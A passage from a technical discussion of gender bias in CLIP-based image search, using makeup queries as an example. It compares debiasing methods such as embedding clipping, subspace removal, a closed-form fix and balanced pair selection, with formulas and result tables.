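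The nearest comparison is *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), which reports systematic bias in how annotators label happiness and anger on men and women. Makeup labels could plausibly be biased in a similar way, since people expect women to wear makeup.

Men's makeup may also be harder to see. Batres and Robinson (2022), in *Makeup increases attractiveness in male faces*, photographed 20 men with and without makeup. A professional artist applied products such as concealer and powder, and was told not to make them too obvious. The 200 people who rated the photographs found the men slightly more attractive with makeup (3.91 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.76 without). The researchers didn't ask the raters whether they noticed the makeup. Pairs of photographs like these, with women included, would make a good test for reviewers because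 we would know which faces had makeup on.

A reviewer who misses concealer on a man might also miss it on a woman, so the miss isn't necessarily a double standard. But such misses would still lower measured recall for men if they wear subtle makeup more often, so the instructions need to specify whether concealer counts. A graded scale could also help. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), five annotators rated each synthetic face on attributes including makeup and hair length, using three to six levels per attribute. Their ratings typically differed by less than one level.

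### Showing the gender mix beside the results

A search page could also label a skew directly. *Data Bias Management* (2023) proposes a label for a search for "nurse" that would show the count in the top 1,000 results, 870 women and 130 men, and women's share of the profession, 89%. Including the reference share is sensible, because the count alone mostly repeats what viewers can already see. The paper does not test whether such a label helps people notice mistakes. The closest evidence is the "formal wear" experiment by Slyman and colleagues, in which one user noticed the skew after looking at contrasting pictures.

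For makeup, a label like the one for "nurse" could be falsely reassuring. It would show that women are 99% of the results and 91% of the people wearing makeup, which looks like a small difference. A label based on the sample of men the search did not return, and a similar sample of women, would show that the search found about 25% of the women wearing makeup and between 1% and 5% of the men wearing it.

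## Removing gender from the embeddings and rebalancing the results

An engineer can also change the ranking itself, either by altering the embeddings so that they carry less information about gender, or by leaving them alone and picking the final images so that women and men appear in chosen proportions. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on everyday captions, occupations and character words, so we partly have to infer how they would affect a search for makeup.

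### Clipping the dimensions most related to gender

Wang and colleagues, who introduced Bias@K in 2021, also proposed an early fix. They made test queries from captions of everyday photographs by replacing or deleting every word that revealed gender, so "a female surfboarder" became "a surfboarder". They used these queries to search sets of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs and measured a Bias@10 of 0.2648 for CLIP. The figure of 6.4 men in ten images mentioned earlier comes from this result, though the formula gives 6.3.

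Their repair, called clipping, deletes some of the roughly 500 numbers in each CLIP embedding. It needs a sample of images with gender labels $g$. For each position $i$ in the embedding, a program estimates the mutual information between the label and the number at that position, $V_i$:

$$I(V_i; g) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(V_i, g)\,\|\,P(V_i)\,P(g)\big)$$

Mutual information is the KL divergence between how often each number and label occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. It is zero when the number contains no information about gender. The program finds the 100 positions with the highest mutual information and deletes them from every image and text embedding. It then ranks the images by the cosine between the shortened embeddings. CLIP does not need to be retrained.

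| Collection | Bias@10 before | Bias@10 after | Recall@10 before | Recall@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, 1,000 images | 0.265 | 0.206 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| MSCOCO, 5,000 images | 0.213 | 0.161 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Flickr30K | 0.359 | 0.295 | 93.6% | 91.3% |

Recall@10 in this test is the share of captions for which the top ten results include the exact photograph described. It does not measure recall by gender.

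Clipping removed about a fifth of the measured bias and lowered recall by two or three percentage points. Deleting many more positions made the search much less accurate. With the heaviest clipping Wang and colleagues tried, Recall@10 on the 1,000-image sets fell to 34.2% and the bias became erratic.

In Google's image results for 100 occupations, clipping reduced the average gap in similarity score between pictures of men and women by 42%, from 0.0111 to 0.0064, but the gap grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

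### Learned prompts

Berg and colleagues changed the query instead in 2022. As Al Sahili and colleagues describe the method, it puts a few artificial words in front of the query. These are lists of numbers that training can adjust freely. A second network, called the adversary, sees only the similarity scores and tries to guess the gender of each person pictured. Training adjusts the artificial words, $\theta$, so that the adversary fails while captions stay close to their own images. In outline, it minimises

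$$\lambda\, L_{\text{match}}(\theta) - L_{\text{adversary}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{match}}$ is a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP, $L_{\text{adversary}}$ is the adversary's error and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Other teams got mixed results with these prompts. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* reports that on Flickr30K, the prompts reduced skew by 13% for CLIP ViT-B/32, increased it by 8% for CLIP ResNet-50 and left it unchanged for XVLM. The researchers reused Berg and colleagues' published prompts on all three models, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

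### Joint removal from text and images

Changing only the query embeddings or only the image embeddings can also move matching texts and images apart. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) found in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* that CLIP's two encoders have different biases. For example, the image encoder linked men with careers, while the text encoder had a significant association between gender and science that the image encoder lacked. Clipping deletes the same positions from both kinds of embedding, so it may miss much of the bias in the text embeddings.

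Their method trains one small network, $B$, to estimate the part of an embedding that reflects gender, and subtracts that part from images and texts alike:

$$t' = t - B(t), \qquad v' = v - B(v)$$

Training keeps CLIP fixed and has two aims. The first is for $B$ to extract matching gender information from an image and its caption. The program measures how similar each extracted part is to a long list of recent embeddings, then reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities. The second aim is for paired phrases, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", to match images equally well after the subtraction.

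The table shows the gender MaxSkew for CLIP ViT-B/16 after each method had learned from FairFace portraits.

| Test photographs | Unaltered CLIP | Clipping | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 0.218 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| FACET (full bodies) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.446 |

Joint removal reduced accuracy only slightly: the share of Flickr captions whose own photograph appeared in the top five results fell from 85.5% to 84.3%. But a correction learned from faces had almost no effect on full-body photographs, which a search for suits or dresses would mostly return.

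### Removing a whole subspace

*Bias Is a Subspace* (2025) offers another reason why clipping leaves so much bias behind. It examines SFID, a similar method that replaces the 100 positions most predictive of gender with neutral values. A linear classifier trained on the altered embeddings of FairFace images still identified gender correctly 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before the change. Of the 100 replaced positions, 37 were also among the 100 most predictive of race, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

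Their own method removes directions instead of positions. A direction combines all the numbers in an embedding in fixed proportions. The program trains a linear classifier to predict gender, finds the direction $u$ (of length 1) on which the classifier relies, and subtracts each embedding's component along it:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

The program then trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings, removes the direction it uses to predict gender, and repeats the process. The removed directions span a subspace. Finally, the program gives every embedding the same component in that subspace, averaged from images whose gender was hardest for a classifier to predict. This helps preserve accuracy, and it doesn't bring back the difference between women and men because the addition is the same for everyone.

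The table shows how well a linear classifier could still guess three attributes of FairFace images from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings.

| Change to the embeddings | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 positions replaced (SFID) | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| 1 gender direction removed | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 gender directions removed | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
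| 10 gender directions removed | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender, so removing five directions eliminates most of the gender information a linear classifier can use. Almost all the information about race and age remains. That is encouraging, but information about makeup or hair may not survive as well, because both are much more closely tied to gender than race and age are.

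### The closed-form solution

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training or gender labels. A language model rewrites the query several times for each gender, turning "a photo of a doctor" into phrases such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". The method averages the embeddings for each gender and takes the difference between the two averages as the gender direction.

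Each embedding has length 1. Let $p$ be the length of its component along the gender direction and $q = \sqrt{1 - p^2}$ the length of the rest. The method shrinks the gender component from $p$ to a smaller value $\alpha$ and stretches the rest so that the total length stays 1. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would remove gender completely but would also move the embedding furthest from its original position. Lian and colleagues instead choose the $\alpha$ that satisfies

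$$\frac{\alpha}{p} = \frac{1 - \alpha p - q\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}}{1 - q}$$

The left side is the fraction of the gender component that remains. The right side is the damage to the embedding, measured as 1 minus its cosine with the original, as a fraction of the damage that complete removal would cause. The equation has an exact solution, which gives the method its name:

$$\alpha = \frac{E - q\sqrt{E^2 - p^2}}{E^2 + q^2}, \qquad E = p + \frac{1 - q}{p}$$

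If the gender component is no more than half the length of the embedding, the formula keeps 38–39% of that component. The method alters the embeddings of both queries and images, and the gender direction's contribution to the similarity score is the product of their gender components. That contribution therefore falls to about 0.38², or 15%, of its original size.

The formula also limits how much any similarity score can change. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings but not search accuracy.

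The next table gives the Flickr30K results for the two newest methods. The subspace method removed five directions.

| Method and model | Skew before | Skew after | Recall@10 before | Recall@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace, CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.188 | 0.118 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| Subspace, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.172 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Subspace, XVLM | 0.236 | 0.186 | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Closed-form, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.203 | 0.118 | 95.4% | 94.9% |

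Both methods reduced skew with almost no loss of recall, but we can't tell from the table which is better because the tests differed. The subspace test measured skew in the top 100 of 1,000 images, while the closed-form test measured it in the top 1,000 from about 3,000 image-caption pairs. The subspace results also varied a lot between runs. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the standard deviation was 0.057 after the repair and 0.099 before it, so the improvement is probably real, but SFID's 0.074 is indistinguishable from the new method's 0.070.

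In Lian and colleagues' own comparison, clipping reduced skew on Flickr30K as much as the closed-form method did, to 0.117, but Recall@10 fell to 91.5%. The closed-form method's main advantage is therefore that it harms retrieval less. Changing only the image embeddings or only the query embeddings left the skew at about 0.13, which supports changing both.

They also tested combinations of gender and skin tone on MSCOCO, where skew fell from 0.134 to 0.101. Skew was measured over the top 1,000 images in a collection of at most 1,368, which is at least 73% of the collection, so we can infer little about a single page of search results.

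### Choosing equal numbers of women and men

Removing gender from the embeddings does not balance the results if the collection is unbalanced. Kong, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023), demonstrated this on Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations. After clipping, the similarity scores had little relation to gender, but the results for most occupations were still about 70% men, which the researchers attribute to the make-up of the collection. (Elsewhere they give its ratio of men to women as 61 to 49.)

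Their alternative leaves the embeddings alone and selects the results in pairs:

1. A program predicts the gender shown in each image and sorts the images into men, women and "not applicable".
2. It takes the image with the highest similarity score from each group.
3. If the average score of the man and the woman is higher than the score of the third image, it adds both of them to the results. Otherwise it adds the third image.
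4. It removes the chosen images from their groups and repeats the last two steps until it has K results.

This resembles using separate thresholds for women and men to get equal numbers of each. The table shows the results with CLIP ViT-B/16. Bias is the absolute value of Bias@100 averaged over the occupations, and recall is the share of an occupation's images that the search finds.

| Method | Bias | Equivalent split | Recall@100 |
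|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 0.623 | 81 to 19 | 58.3% |
| Learned prompts | 0.637 | 82 to 18 | 59.3% |
| Clipping | 0.377 | 69 to 31 | 47.0% |
| Pairs, gender from a trained classifier | 0.140 | 57 to 43 | 50.3% |
| Pairs, gender from CLIP's scores for "man" and "woman" | 0.097 | 55 to 45 | 49.8% |
| Pairs, gender from CLIP's scores for the query with "male" or "female" added | 0.056 | 53 to 47 | 46.1% |
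| Pairs, gender from human labels | 0 | 50 to 50 | 49.1% |

Using pairs balanced the results much better than altering the embeddings did, and all the remaining imbalance came from errors in predicting gender. The classifier that Kong and colleagues trained on other photographs did worse than CLIP's predictions, probably because the occupation images differed from its training data.

Recall fell by nine percentage points even with human labels, because most occupations in the collection are not evenly divided between men and women. If 90 of the 100 images for an occupation show men, a balanced top 100 can include only 50 of those images and the 10 of women, so at least 40 of the results must come from other occupations.

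Selecting pairs also makes the first result less accurate. With Flickr30K captions, the right photograph ranked first in 41.2% of searches, down from 67.2%, although it still appeared in the top ten in 92.6%, down from 93.6%. When the search returns only one image (K = 1), the program has to choose a man or a woman at random, because the caption no longer specifies which.

Kong and colleagues note two other limits. The collection must include enough suitable images of both genders. Someone must also decide which queries are neutral, because the method would otherwise fill half of the results for "male doctor" with women.

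### Side effects on race and other labels

Changing a model to reduce gender bias can also change its other associations. The So-B-IT audit by Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) included a CLIP model altered with Berg and colleagues' method. Of the four models compared, it had the least gender skew and the most racial skew in the top 100 FairFace images. Compared with the original CLIP, it associated words like "ambitious" and "rich" more with white people and less with Asian people. The gap between Middle Eastern men and women in association with "terrorist" also grew.

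The repair may not have caused all of this. The audit compared an altered CLIP ViT-B/16 with the original CLIP ViT-B/32, so some of the difference could come from the architecture. A fair test would compare the same model before and after the repair.

Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with three methods: the learned prompts, Bias Prompts and SANER. Bias Prompts uses phrases such as "male" and "female" to find a gender direction, and removes it from text embeddings only. SANER adds a small trained layer that makes a neutral text equally similar to its male and female versions, and leaves texts that specify a gender unchanged. The table shows the results for crime-related labels on FairFace images. The gaps are relative, as in their comparison of training data.

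| Model and method | Gender gap | Race gap | Images given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Bias Prompts | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Bias Prompts | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (2 billion pairs), Bias Prompts | 2.65 → 0.79 | 4.02 → 6.84 | 3% → 14% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (2 billion pairs), learned prompts | 2.65 → 1.96 | 4.02 → 6.64 | 3% → 3% |
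| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (2 billion pairs), SANER | 2.65 → 1.92 | 4.02 → 2.93 | 3% → 3% |

In the first row, the gender gap almost disappeared, but the race gap grew. More than three times as many people also got a crime label, which may partly explain why the gender gap narrowed. The same method widened the gender gap on the larger CLIP model. SANER reduced both gaps in the last row, but it increased the gender gap from 2.18 to 2.84 for the version of this model trained on 400 million pairs.

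Bias Prompts was the only method Al Sahili and colleagues tested on OpenAI's CLIP, because they said its weights are closed, although OpenAI has released them. Their experiment also measured labelling rather than search, so it doesn't show that removing gender would skew a makeup search by race. It is still a good reason to check the racial mix of the results before and after any repair.

### Why makeup and beards are harder cases

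An ideal repair for "doctor" would remove gender and keep everything about medicine, but makeup and beards overlap with gender, so removing gender completely also removes some information about them. If embeddings hold no information about gender, any threshold on their scores selects the same share of women as of men, which is the equal selection described earlier. A perfect makeup search of the example collection would select different shares, so these embeddings can't identify makeup perfectly.

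Existing methods remove gender only partly, and how much of the appearance concept they remove with it depends on how they find the gender direction. A classifier that learns to separate women from men in photographs will use makeup and beards if they help, so the subspace method may remove some of the information a makeup search needs. Clipping may also remove some of it. Judging by how it works rather than by test results, the closed-form method seems safer for makeup. It compares phrases such as "a man wearing makeup" and "a woman wearing makeup", and because both mention makeup, most of its meaning should cancel out in the difference between their embeddings.

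Lian and colleagues tested one appearance attribute, blond hair, on 39,829 CelebA images. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled each person as blond or not, and they compared its accuracy for young men, older men, young women and older women. After the closed-form repair, the model recognised blond hair slightly better, with the F-score rising from 54.0 to 56.5. The average gap between groups in the share of people labelled correctly fell from 25.1 to 23.6 percentage points, and a second measure, for the worse of the two labels, fell from 45.0 to 40.1. These two measures can't both follow the paper's formulas, because with four groups the second would imply an average gap of at least 34 points. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

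Removing gender can also damage the concept being searched for. An older method in the same test removes from the text everything it shares with the male and female versions of the phrase, and the F-score fell to 49.3. Lian and colleagues explain that "a male doctor" also contains "doctor", so the method removes part of the wanted meaning. A search for "blond" could lose some of its meaning in the same way.

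The hair test therefore shows that a mild repair can narrow the gaps a little while leaving an appearance concept intact. However, the test used a labelling task rather than a search, and it didn't separate the effect of gender from that of age. The result also may not hold for makeup or beards, which are more closely tied to gender than hair colour is.

In the earlier threshold example, wearing makeup raises the average score by 2 and being a woman raises it by 0.68. The table shows the top 100 results in that example under different repairs, with rounded numbers. The third row assumes that removing gender also halves the effect of makeup on the score.

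| Repair | Women in makeup | Men in makeup | Women without | Men without | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| Gender removed, makeup intact | 87 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 96% |
| Gender removed, half the makeup effect lost | 61 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 67% |
| Equal numbers, correct gender labels | 50 | 22 | 0 | 28 | 71% |
| Equal numbers, half the men in makeup labelled as women | 49 | 13 | 0 | 38 | 61% |

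The ideal repair, in the second row, gives women and men who wear makeup the same chance of appearing. It still returns about 89 women because most people wearing makeup in this collection are women. If half the makeup effect is lost, the results include about 26 men and look fairer by any measure based on an even split, but most of those men wear no makeup.

Forcing equal numbers of men and women finds many more of the men in makeup, 22 of the 40, but also returns 28 bare-faced men. Unless someone reviews the results and deletes the mistakes, this would be a poor way to build a test set, because nearly all the women but fewer than half of the men would be wearing makeup. If the gender classifier labels half of the men in makeup as women, the search finds only 13 of the 40.

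Removing gender may also weaken the simplest way to correct a biased search, asking for "a man wearing makeup". The recall tests on captions can't detect this because the researchers deleted all the gender words from the queries. Lian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that uses a CLIP-type text encoder. When they asked it for a specific gender, such as a male dentist, 75.4% of the pictures matched. This fell to 53.4% after the older projection method and 74.6% after the closed-form repair. An engineer who alters the embeddings should therefore keep the originals and use them for any query that names a gender.
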